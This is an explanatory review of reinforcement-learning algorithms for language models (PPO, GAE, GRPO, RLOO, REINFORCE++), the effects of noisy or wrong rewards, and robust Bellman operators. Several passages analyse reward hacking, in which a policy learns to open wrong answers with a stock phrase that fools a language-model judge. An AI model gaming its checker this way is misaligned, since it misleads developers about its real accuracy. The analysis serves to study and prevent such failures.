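# Robust Bellman operators and policy optimisation from noisy rewards in large language models: the evidence on stability and transfer

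## How language models are trained on rewards, and what a value estimate does

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, the result receives a numerical score called the reward, and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers apply it to large language models after their long initial training on text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a reward model, a network that researchers fit to people's choices between pairs of responses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the response, for instance by comparing its final answer with a stored one. Either kind of reward can be wrong. Several proposed remedies change the value estimate, which is the training algorithm's prediction of how a half-written response will score. One of them makes that prediction pessimistic, following the "robust Bellman operator"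 of control theory. The possible effect of such a change depends on what the value estimate does in ordinary training, and some of the most popular algorithms don't use one.

### A response as a series of decisions

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process, which has states, actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) maps these parts onto text. The state sₜ is the prompt plus the tokens (words or pieces of words) written so far, and the action oₜ is the next token. The policy π(oₜ | sₜ) is the language model itself, which assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary.

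When a language model generates text, the next state is the old state with the new token appended, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. Once the prompt is given, all the randomness therefore comes from the policy's own sampling. A robot, by contrast, may end up in two different places after sending the same command to its motors twice.

In the common setup described by Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) in *Back to Basics*, only the token that ends the response earns a reward, and γ is 1. The return, meaning the sum of rewards from a given token to the end, is therefore the same number R at every token of a response.

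One example illustrates all the algorithms below. The prompt is a mathematics problem, the policy generates four responses, and the checker gives them rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1.

### Value, advantage and the Bellman equation

The value V(s) is the expected return if the current policy finishes the response from state s. With 0/1 rewards, it is the probability that the policy will reach an answer the checker accepts. If two of four sampled responses succeed, the estimated value of the bare prompt is about 0.5. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) defines the advantage of an action as A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s. A positive advantage means the token was better than the policy's average behaviour at that point.

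Values at neighbouring states constrain one another. The Bellman equation states how:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The outer sum runs over actions and the inner sum over possible next states s′. Robust versions apply a worst case to the inner sum. In text generation, each action leads to only one next state, so the inner sum has a single term. If γ = 1 and there is no reward before the end, the current value is the average of the values one token later, weighted by the probability of each token. For example, if the policy opens with one token 60% of the time, leading to a state with value 0.7, and another 40% of the time, leading to a state with value 0.2, the prompt has value 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5.

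Training needs a direction in which to move the model's weights, and the policy gradient supplies it:

∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇log π(oₜ | sₜ) · (R − b(sₜ)) ]

Each token's log-probability moves up or down in proportion to the return minus a baseline b, which may be any quantity that does not depend on the token just chosen. The baseline adds no bias to the gradient estimate, because the probabilities of all next tokens sum to 1 whatever the model's parameters are, so Σₐ π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s) = ∇1 = 0, and multiplying by b(s) leaves 0. The baseline does change the estimate's variance. With b = 0, the two right responses in the example each get weight 1 and the two wrong ones get weight 0. With b = 0.5, the weights are +0.5 and −0.5, so the wrong responses also contribute to the update. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, note that under suitable conditions the baseline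 that minimises variance is the value itself.

A value estimate can also stand in for the part of the return still to come. An error in a baseline adds some noise to the update, but an error in an estimate used this way shifts the update's average direction, and collecting more samples does not remove that shift.

### Generalised advantage estimation

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), from the 2015 paper, sets how much of the second job the value estimate gets. It starts from the one-step surprise δₜ and works backwards from the end of the response:

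δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Aₜ = δₜ + γλAₜ₊₁

Values and advantages after the last token are zero. The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that the first response, which earned a reward of 1, has only three tokens, and that the value model predicts 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8 before each of them. With γ = 1 the recursion gives:

| Token | V before it | δ | A, λ = 0 | A, λ = 0.5 | A, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
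| 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.10 | +0.15 | +0.50 |
| 2 | 0.4 | +0.4 | +0.40 | +0.50 | +0.60 |
| 3 | 0.8 | +0.2 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |

At λ = 0, the first token has a negative advantage inside a correct response only because the value model's prediction dropped after it. The drop may be right, if the token was a poor start from which the policy recovered, or it may just as well be the value model's error. At λ = 1, the temporal-difference errors add up and every intermediate prediction cancels, leaving Aₜ = R − V(sₜ), in which the value is only a baseline.

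The same choice decides what the value model learns from. This model is typically a copy of the starting policy (or of the reward model) with its word-predicting layer replaced by a single numerical output, as *VinePPO* (2024) describes. Training reduces the squared gap between V(sₜ) and a target. PPO implementations compute that target from the GAE advantage, a practice that *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out. Adding the old prediction back gives

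targetₜ = Aₜ + V_old(sₜ)

and at λ = 1 with no discounting this is (R − V_old(sₜ)) + V_old(sₜ) = R. Every position in the first and fourth responses gets the target 1, and every position in the second and third gets 0. No next-state value enters. At λ = 0 the three targets in the table's response would be 0.4, 0.8 and 1, so that all but the last are the model's own predictions one token later, a sampled form of the Bellman equation.

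With λ = 1, the value model has four targets at the prompt: 1, 0, 0 and 1. The single number that minimises the squared error is their mean, 0.5.

Most of the language-model work cited here uses λ at or near 1. Ahmadian and colleagues trained Llama-7B models on a preference dataset with λ at 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, and the reward fell steadily as λ fell. They argue that a pretrained policy already concentrates its probability on a few tokens, so a lower λ has little noise to remove and adds bias for little benefit. *VinePPO* also reports its best results at 1, and *TPPO* (2026) uses γ = λ = 1 in its main experiments. In the 2015 paper, lower values had worked better for simulated walking robots.

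Response length also matters, because a surprise ℓ steps ahead reaches the current token with weight λ to the power ℓ. At λ = 0.95, that weight is about 0.6% after a hundred tokens, so a reward at the end of several thousand tokens of reasoning has hardly any effect on the first tokens. *VAPO* (2025) therefore recommends λ = 1 for the value model's target and sets the λ of the policy update separately, so "PPO with a value model" can involve two values of λ.

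*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) reports that a value model initialised from a reward model starts with a systematic error. Reward models are trained to score finished responses, so they assign low scores to incomplete text early in a response. This low baseline inflates the advantages of early tokens, and the policy drifts towards short answers. The paper proposes training the value model on observed returns from a frozen policy before updating the policy.

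### The PPO update

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) reuses each batch of responses for several small updates, and limits how much any token can gain from them. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, maximise

E[ min( wₜAₜ , clip(wₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aₜ ) ], with wₜ = π(oₜ | sₜ) / π_old(oₜ | sₜ)

π_old is the policy that generated the responses, and ε is typically 0.2. PPO computes advantages with GAE, using a learned value model as the baseline. If a token has an advantage of +0.5, raising its probability increases the objective until it reaches 1.2 times the old probability. Beyond that, the clipped term is smaller and the gradient is zero. If the advantage is −0.5, lowering the probability increases the objective only until it reaches 0.8 times the old one. When the ratio has moved in the direction opposite to the one the advantage favours,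 the minimum is the unclipped term, so the full gradient still applies.

Clipping greatly improved results on seven simulated robot tasks, where the average normalised score was 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 without any limit. Language models may need clipping less. Ahmadian and colleagues switched it off in their preference-training runs and saw no meaningful change. When it was on, it affected less than 5% of the loss per batch.

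### Baselines without a value model

PPO can require four networks in memory at once: the policy, a reference copy, the reward model and the value model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) removed the last of these, partly for the cost and partly because a reward that arrives only at the final token makes it hard to train a value that is accurate at every token. Its method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples G responses to one prompt and gives all tokens of response i the advantage

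GRPO: Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁…R_G)) / std(R₁…R_G)

The baseline is the average reward of the group. The rest of the objective is PPO's clipped form, averaged over the tokens of each response. Liu and colleagues drop both the division by the standard deviation and the division by response length, and call the result Dr.GRPO:

Dr.GRPO: Aᵢ = Rᵢ − mean(R₁…R_G)

Its baseline is again the group's average. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues brought to preference training, takes the baseline for each response from the other responses only:

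RLOO: Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (1/(G − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ Rⱼ

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, take the baseline from the whole training batch, which may hold a thousand responses to many prompts. A variant for reasoning tasks subtracts the group's average first and applies the batch statistics to what is left:

REINFORCE++: Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean_batch(R)) / std_batch(R)

REINFORCE++ with group baseline: A′ᵢ = Rᵢ − mean(R₁…R_G), then Aᵢ = (A′ᵢ − mean_batch(A′)) / std_batch(A′)

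For the prompt with rewards 1, 0, 0, 1, suppose that 30% of all responses in the batch are right, and that the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.4 across the batch once each group's average is gone. The advantages are then:

| Method | Right response | Wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, λ = 1, first token, V = 0.5 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| GRPO | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Dr.GRPO | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| RLOO | +0.67 | −0.67 |
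| REINFORCE++ | +1.53 | −0.65 |
| REINFORCE++ with group baseline | +1.25 | −1.25 |

At the first token, a well-trained value model and the group's average estimate the same quantity, so PPO and Dr.GRPO have equivalent baselines. After that, PPO's baseline changes as the response unfolds, while the other methods give every step in a response the same credit, whether the step is good or careless.

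RLOO's figures are exactly 4/3 of Dr.GRPO's because the group average in Dr.GRPO includes the response's own reward, which breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the response being evaluated. Gong and colleagues show that this shrinks the expected gradient to (G − 1)/G of the true one, which is three quarters here. Liu and colleagues call Dr.GRPO unbiased, which is correct up to this constant factor, and a slightly larger learning rate compensates for it.

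GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives more weight to prompts that are nearly always or nearly never solved, which Liu and colleagues call a difficulty bias. For 0/1 rewards and a success rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), the form that El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) use in *Noise-corrected GRPO*. A single right answer among 64 attempts therefore gets an advantage of about 7.9 under GRPO, against 0.98 under Dr.GRPO. Because GRPO also divides by length, each token of a wrong 400-token response is penalised a quarter as much as each token of a wrong 100-token response, so the policy can reduce the penalty per token by writing longer wrong responses. Liu and colleagues found the length division in all five open-source PPO implementations they inspected, although the PPO objective, as they state it, does not include it.

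Hu and colleagues raise another objection to GRPO's divisor, that it approaches zero when rewards are nearly equal and makes the advantage explode. The worry seems overstated, because no standardised score in a group of G can exceed √(G − 1), about 1.7 for four responses. With a graded reward, however, standardising can give a trivial difference between responses the same advantages as a large one. With 0/1 rewards, the responses in a group either differ by a full point or all receive the same reward, in which case every advantage is zero. Plain REINFORCE++ still learns from a group with equal rewards. If all four answers are right, each beats the batch average, so all four gain probability.

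### The penalty for leaving the reference model

Many of these methods add a term that holds the policy near a reference model π_ref, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning:

J = E[R] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets the weight of the penalty for that movement. PPO for language models usually includes the penalty in each token's reward, as −β log(π(oₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(oₜ | sₜ)). With β = 0.01, the penalty reduces the reward by about 0.007 for a token that has become twice as likely as under the reference. The value model's target at λ = 1 is then the final reward minus the penalties still to come. Plain REINFORCE++ also includes the penalty in the reward. GRPO instead puts it directly in the loss, using for each token the estimate x − log x − 1 with x = π_ref/π, which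 is never negative.

RLVR papers differ on whether to penalise the policy for drifting. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) keeps the penalty in its GRPO objective, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leaves it out. Liu and colleagues also remove it by setting β to zero. They argue that a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, while a rule-based checker doesn't have this limit. This argument holds only if the checker is correct on whatever the policy writes. El Mansouri and colleagues cite language-model judges that accept wrong solutions because they contain a stock phrase, and a policy trained without the penalty could learn to produce that phrase.

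## What wrong rewards do to PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE updates

Papers on noisy rewards use "noise" for at least four different things. The most important difference is whether the errors cancel when training averages over many responses or add up, so that the policy learns something false. Errors that cancel still slow training down.

### Four kinds of wrong reward

Random flips are the easiest kind of wrong reward to analyse. The checker reaches the right verdict, but chance sometimes reverses it, regardless of the response. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a checker by its false-positive rate ρ0, the chance that a wrong answer earns a reward, and its false-negative rate ρ1, the chance that a right answer earns none. Researchers mostly create random flips on purpose so that they can set the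 noise level exactly.

Wrong reference answers are mistakes in the stored answers that the checker uses for comparison. Whenever an affected prompt comes up, the checker rejects every right response and rewards any response that reproduces the stored mistake. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them (62%). Pseudo-labels, which are majority votes over a model's own outputs, can be wrong in the same way. Some wrong references are answers that the policy never produces, and these waste a prompt without misleading anyone, a distinction drawn from Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*

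Checker errors occur when the reference is right but the comparison fails. Rule-based checkers tend to reject right answers in an unexpected format. Cai and colleagues cite an analysis in which over 38% of the responses that a rule-based checker had marked wrong were in fact right. That figure is a share of rejections, whereas ρ1 is the share of right responses that are rejected. If the checker rejected half of all responses and accepted no wrong ones, the 38% would correspond to a ρ1 of about 28%. Language-model judges tend to accept wrong answers instead, with false-positive rates of 35% to 66.8% when an answer opens with a phrase like "Let's solve this problem step by step".

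A learned reward model scores responses without a reference answer. It relies on features that correlated with human approval in its training data, and its errors depend on those features. If it overrates long or confident answers, it does so consistently, so a policy can learn to write them.

### Why random flips leave the average direction intact

Let R\* be the true reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let R̃ be the reward that the checker hands out. A right answer then earns 1 − ρ1 on average and a wrong one earns ρ0. With a perfect checker the gap between them is 1, and with random flips it is 1 − ρ0 − ρ1. In one line:

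E[R̃ | R\*] = ρ0 + (1 − ρ0 − ρ1) R\*

Putting this into the policy gradient gives

E[R̃ ∇log π] = (1 − ρ0 − ρ1) E[R\* ∇log π] + ρ0 E[∇log π]

The last term is zero, for the same reason that a baseline adds no bias. The remaining term is the clean gradient multiplied by a constant. With ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2, the average update has 70% of its clean length and points in the same direction. If the rewards for right and wrong answers flip with the same probability p, the factor is 1 − 2p, which is 0.2 at 40% flips and 0 at 50%. Above 50% the factor is negative, and training moves the policy away from right answers.

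*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses how the same quantity, known in statistics as Youden's index J, affects the whole course of training. In that analysis, the share of wrong answers to a prompt shrinks towards zero if J is positive, has no systematic drift if J is zero, and grows until wrong answers dominate if J is negative. When J is positive, noise mainly changes how long training takes.

Wrong rewards can delay learning considerably. If the policy solves a prompt half the time and 40% of rewards are flipped, the average update shrinks to a fifth of its original size. Each response still has an advantage of +0.5 or −0.5, so individual updates vary as much as before. A batch therefore needs about 25 times as many responses to restore the original signal-to-noise ratio.

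On hard prompts, even low error rates mean that most rewards go to wrong answers. If the policy solves a prompt 5% of the time and both error rates are 10%, then 4.5% of responses earn a deserved reward and 9.5% earn an undeserved one. The average update direction is still correct, since a right answer has a 90% chance of a reward and a wrong answer has a 10% chance. GRPO's division by the standard deviation weakens the signal further. In a large group, the standard deviation rises from 0.22 with clean rewards to 0.35 with noisy ones, so the gap in advantage between right and wrong answers falls by half, from 4.6 to 2.3, while the raw reward gap falls by only a fifth.

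### Errors that depend on the response

The derivation rests on two assumptions, which Cai and colleagues state openly. The error rates must be the same for every prompt and response, and once we know whether a response is right, the flip must have nothing to do with what else the policy wrote. Real checkers violate both. To see what goes wrong, split the average reward into two parts:

E[R̃] = P(right and accepted) + P(wrong and accepted)

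Training raises the sum. If the chance of acceptance depends only on whether an answer is right or wrong, the policy can raise the sum only by getting more answers right. If the chance varies among wrong answers, the policy can also raise the sum by replacing some wrong answers with other wrong answers that are more likely to be accepted.

An error rate measured before training is a poor guide to the error rate later on. Suppose that a judge accepts 90% of right answers, 5% of ordinary wrong ones, and 60% of wrong ones that open with a stock phrase. The policy answers a prompt correctly 5% of the time, and it opens a tenth of its wrong answers, but none of its right ones, with the phrase. Overall, the false-positive rate ρ0 is only 10.5% and the false-negative rate ρ1 is 10%. The average reward is about 0.145, so right answers have an average advantage of +0.76 and wrong answers with the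 phrase have +0.46. But wrong answers with the phrase are nearly twice as common, at 9.5% of all answers. Multiplying advantage by frequency gives 0.043 for the phrase and 0.038 for right answers, so the phrase initially has slightly more influence on the update. As the phrase spreads, ρ0 climbs towards 60%. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of work on verifier noise, makes the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives.

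Wrong reference answers are even worse for the prompts they affect. Every correct response is marked wrong, so ρ1 = 1 for that prompt and the factor 1 − ρ0 − ρ1 becomes −ρ0, which is zero at best. Sampling more responses does not correct this. Training can still succeed overall because all prompts share one set of weights, and what the model learns from correctly labelled prompts carries over to the others.

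### One false positive in a group of eight

In GRPO, a single wrong reward can create an update where there should be none. Suppose the policy writes eight responses to a hard prompt, and all eight are wrong. With correct rewards they all receive 0, so the group contributes no update. If the checker accepts one of them by mistake, the group's mean reward is 0.125 and its standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.331. The accepted response gets an advantage of 0.875/0.331 ≈ +2.65, and each of the others gets −0.125/0.331 ≈ −0.38. The advantage of +2.65 is √7, the largest GRPO can assign in a group of eight. All eight advantages would be the same if the accepted response were actually correct.

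| Method | Flipped response | Each of the other seven | Each response without the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0 |
| Dr.GRPO | +0.875 | −0.125 | 0 |
| RLOO | +1.00 | −0.14 | 0 |
| REINFORCE++, 30% of the batch rewarded | +1.53 | −0.65 | −0.65 |
| PPO, λ = 1, first token, V = 0.05 | +0.95 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Part of the difference between GRPO and Dr.GRPO is scale, which adjusting the learning rate could offset. A fairer comparison divides each method's advantage for the flipped response by its advantage for a right answer in an evenly split group, which is +1 for GRPO and +0.5 for Dr.GRPO. The false positive then gets 2.65 times the weight of that right answer under GRPO and 1.75 times under Dr.GRPO.

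With a false positive rate ρ0 of 5%, about 34% of groups of eight wrong responses contain at least one false positive. *Checking the Checkers* describes how DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups in which all responses receive the same reward. If the policy never solves a prompt, this filter keeps only groups in which the checker made a mistake.

If the checker wrongly accepts one of the eight responses at random, each is equally likely to benefit, and its expected advantage is 1/8 × 2.65 − 7/8 × 0.38 = 0. The false updates then cancel over many groups, although they add a lot of variance. If the checker always accepts the response with the stock phrase, the false updates accumulate.

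### What PPO's value model averages out

PPO's value model also trains on the noisy rewards. At λ = 1 its target is R̃, so under random flips it learns ρ0 + (1 − ρ0 − ρ1)V(s) instead of the true value V(s). For a prompt that the policy never solves, with ρ0 at 5%, this is 0.05, the figure in the table. A single flip barely changes the prediction because the model fits one function to thousands of prompts, unless repeated passes over the same data let it memorise individual verdicts. When one of eight responses is flipped, the other seven therefore keep an advantage of −0.05 under PPO, while under GRPO their advantage falls from 0 to −0.38.

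The response with the flipped reward still gets an advantage of +0.95, because its advantage is R̃ − V(s) and R̃ is the single mistaken verdict. A better value model makes the baseline more stable but does not correct R̃. Lowering λ would weaken the verdict's influence on early tokens, but errors in the value model would then bias the update.

The averaging does harm when errors follow a pattern. In the stock-phrase example, a well-trained value model predicts 0.145 before the phrase and 0.6 after it, so the phrase gets an average advantage of about +0.46, while the tokens after it average zero. GRPO spreads the same undeserved credit over the entire response, so PPO reinforces the exploit more precisely. Similarly, on a prompt with a wrong reference answer, the value model converges to the probability of reproducing the wrong answer, and the rewards for that prompt contain nothing that would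 correct it.

### How much noise training tolerates

Two papers from 2025 reported that training can still work when many rewards are wrong. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with PPO at λ = 1 on 57,000 mathematics problems. For each question, they flipped the rewards of all four responses together with probability p. On MATH-500, a test of 500 competition-style problems, accuracy rose from 5% to a peak of 75.85% without flips and 72.02% with 40% flips. At 50%, training collapsed. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B also learned with 40% flips, though more slowly. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B did badly even with clean rewards, and its accuracy fell to zero at 30% flips.

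Lv and colleagues explain the tolerance by arguing that a response with a wrong result often contains sound reasoning, so rewarding it does little harm. To test this, they stopped checking answers and instead rewarded 40 stock phrases, such as "we know that", at 0.025 each, with a penalty for repetition. Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then declined as responses grew so long that they reached the length limit. This is good evidence that the model needed little information about right answers to reach that accuracy.

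The flipping results can be explained without that, though. Random flips at 40% leave a fifth of the average update, still in the right direction, and flips at 50% leave none of it, which roughly matches the results. The low starting score also exaggerates the gain. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, measured 41.6% on MATH-500 for untrained Qwen2.5-7B, so much of the rise from 5% probably came from the model learning to put its answer where the checker could read it.

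Wrong rewards did more harm when Lv and colleagues used learned reward models on open-ended questions. They trained the same policy with reward models that picked the better response 85%, 75% and 65% of the time, then had GPT-4o compare the trained policies' responses. The policy trained with the 85% model beat the one trained with the 75% model by a net 4 points and the one trained with the 65% model by 25. The least accurate model's scores were also clustered near the middle, with a variance of 0.067 against 0.194 for the most accurate, so its errors may not be the only reason its policy did worse.

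Shao and colleagues found that GRPO could improve a model's maths score even with spurious rewards. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had trained further on mathematics and which scored 49.4% on MATH-500 at the start. Rewarding correct answers added 29.1 percentage points. Rewarding only answers that matched a wrong majority-vote label added 24.1, rewarding responses by coin toss added 21.4, and rewarding any answer inside a box added 13.8. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models gained clearly from every reward except the random one. Llama models and the Allen Institute's OLMo models mostly stagnated or got worse with the spurious rewards.

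A coin toss carries no information about correctness, so the derivation above predicts no average movement. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to PPO-style clipping, which GRPO keeps and the derivation omits. If the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.9, its probability ratio can't reach the upper limit of 1.2, because no probability exceeds 1, but it can fall below the lower limit of 0.8. Below that limit, clipping removes the downward push from negative advantages and keeps the upward push from positive ones. Under random rewards the two would otherwise cancel, so the net effect favours what the policy already tended to write.

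One such habit that helped this model was writing Python code as part of its reasoning, without being able to run it, which it did in 65% of its MATH-500 responses. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, and the rest 28.0%. Training on spurious rewards raised the share of responses with code above 90%. Forcing responses to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training, but the same prompt cut Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, although single runs rose or fell by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise describes clipped updates under random rewards as mainly changing the policy's entropy, meaning how widely it spreads its choices.

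Other researchers suspect memorisation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) points to test problems in the model's pretraining data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for network layers that switch the model to memorised answers. One result in *Spurious Rewards* fits this suspicion. On AIME 2025, a competition whose problems postdate the models' training data, rewards other than the correct answers changed accuracy by only −0.4 to +4.5 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model prompted with a few worked examples. In the February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues write that large gains on Qwen models need not reflect real improvements in capability.

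Zhu and Kang sampled 20 items from the wrong-label dataset used in *Spurious Rewards* and found that 8 of the answers were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form. They then asked GPT-5 Pro for all valid answers to each problem, compared these with the labels by program and by a GPT-5 judge, and inspected samples by hand until they found no judging errors in 100. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems with labels judged wrong. If only 16.4% of the original labels were right, a sample of 20 would contain 8 or more right answers only about 1% of the time, so the cleaned set may still contain right answers.

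Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the cleaned wrong labels gave scores 9.0 points below clean training on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC. These scores were no better than those from rewarding the answer format alone. The drop in scores grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 with 100%. With several attempts per problem, the model trained on wrong labels scored up to 6.1 points below the untrained model. Zhu and Kang call the mechanism a confirmation loop. The wrong labels came from the model's own answers, so it reproduced them easily, collected 149% more reward than on clean labels, and stopped exploring sooner.

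They also tried five alternatives to plain GRPO with half the labels wrong, including Dr.GRPO and one of Cai and colleagues' corrections for flipped rewards. They gave that correction the true noise rate. None of the five consistently beat plain GRPO by more than 2 points, and all stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on clean data.

| Study | Model and algorithm | Reward | MATH-500 score relative to clean training |
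|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 40% of questions flipped | −3.8 |
| Shao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO | Wrong labels, not re-checked | −5.0 |
| Shao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO | Coin toss | −7.7 |
| Shao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO | Answer format only | −15.3 |
| Zhu and Kang | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO | Wrong labels, re-checked | −9.0 |

Zhu and Kang's evidence does not fully support their conclusion that the earlier findings are invalid. Re-checking the labels widened the gap to clean training from 5 points to 9. On their own noise curve, having 16.4% of the labels right adds about 1.5 points, or nearly 4 if the true share was closer to the 40% in their first sample. Both figures are far below the 24-point gain over the untrained model. The format-only reward uses no labels, but its gap to clean training also differed, from 15 points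 in one paper to roughly 9 or less in the other, so some of the disagreement must come from the training setup. A run on the uncleaned labels in the new setup would separate the effect of the labels from that of the setup, but Zhu and Kang don't report one.

Their test of random annotations doesn't refute the coin-toss result either. Training with random numbers as reference answers left the policy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model, but a random reference still rewards one particular answer, which a coin toss doesn't do.

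They object that Lv and colleagues' random flips are a poor model of practice, where checkers are usually deterministic and errors are tied to particular questions. This objection seems right, and it matters more than the dispute about contamination because the favourable derivation holds only for random flips. But their introduction mistakenly describes the 2025 result as learning from random rewards, when training in fact collapsed at the 50% level, where the rewards were random.

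*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also used wrong reference answers, replacing correct ones with the model's own most frequent mistake. When up to 30% of the answers were wrong, test scores stayed close to those from clean training in most of the seven combinations of model and subject. Qwen tolerated 70% wrong answers on mathematics and science, but Llama degraded at 50%, as did Qwen on graph problems. So tolerance seems to depend on how well the model already handles the subject, which agrees with the Llama results from 2025.

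The most realistic test used the human errors in BIRD. Zhu and Kang trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the 600 original examples and on the corrected versions. Training on the originals, 62% of which were faulty, gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points lower on a separately corrected test set. Because this experiment doesn't depend on behaviour specific to Qwen2.5-Math or on synthetic noise, it is the best guide here to how much wrong labels reduce accuracy in practice, at least for database queries.

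## The robust Bellman operator and what it becomes when the output is text

The pessimistic value estimate comes from operations research, where the transition probabilities were uncertain. Planners estimated from past data how often each action leads to each next state, then computed the best policy as if the estimates were exact. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, observe that small errors in these probabilities can ruin such a policy. Both replace the single estimate with a set of plausible ones and look for the policy with the best worst case. The journal versions are Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), the latter titled *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*.

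### The worst case at every step

For each state s and action a, let 𝒫(s, a) be the uncertainty set, a collection of probability distributions over the next state. The robust Bellman operator T turns one table of values V into another:

(TV)(s) = maxₐ min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σₛ′ p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

The minimum gives each action's value under its worst distribution, and the maximum then selects the action with the highest worst-case value. For evaluating a fixed policy, an average over the policy's actions replaces the maximum. If every set contains only one distribution, T is the ordinary Bellman operator.

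The reward function in this formula is assumed to be known. But Iyengar lets the reward depend on the next state, so uncertainty about the reward can be expressed as uncertainty about the transition. For a language model, one could add two end states, "accepted" with reward 1 and "rejected" with reward 0. An unreliable checker would then make it uncertain which end state follows the last token.

T computes the true worst case only under a condition called rectangularity. If an adversary chooses the transition probabilities to hurt the policy, rectangularity means that its choice for one state and action doesn't limit any later choice. Iyengar shows how assuming this can mislead, using an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, announces whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. The chance of red is 1/3 whatever the mix of blue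 and green. But a rectangular adversary can assume at the first step that all 60 balls are green, which makes the chance of "not green" 1/3, and at the second step that all 60 are blue, which makes the chance of red 1/3 given that the ball isn't green. Multiplying the two gives a worst case of 1/9 for red, which no actual urn could produce.

The same freedom lets the adversary change the probabilities each time the process returns to a state. Nilim and El Ghaoui would prefer an adversary who must choose the probabilities only once, but that problem seems hard to solve, so they solve the rectangular one as a bound. Iyengar proves that the two adversaries lower the return equally for any policy that always acts the same way in a given state.

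Text only grows, so a response can't visit the same state twice. The urn problem still applies, though, because a judge that accepts a stock phrase on one prompt will probably accept it on the next. A rectangular set treats the two verdicts as separate, so it includes combinations of errors that no real judge would make.

Robust policies can also do worse than ordinary ones when the estimated probabilities are correct. Iyengar compared the two on randomly generated problems about when to stop a process, with uncertainty sets at the 95% confidence level. Under the estimated probabilities, the robust policies achieved about 15% less value than the ordinary policy, but their worst case was more than 2.5 times as good. Iyengar calls these experiments preliminary.

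### Why repeated application converges

Suppose two value tables U and V differ by at most d in any state. For a fixed action and distribution p, the rewards are the same, so the updated values differ by γ Σ p(s′)[U(s′) − V(s′)]. An average of differences can't exceed the largest difference, so this is at most γd.

Now let p\* be the worst distribution for V. The worst case for U is no higher than U's result under p\*, and that result is at most γd above V's worst case. Swapping U and V gives the same limit in the other direction, and the same reasoning covers the maximum over actions. Therefore

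maxₛ |(TU)(s) − (TV)(s)| ≤ γ maxₛ |U(s) − V(s)|

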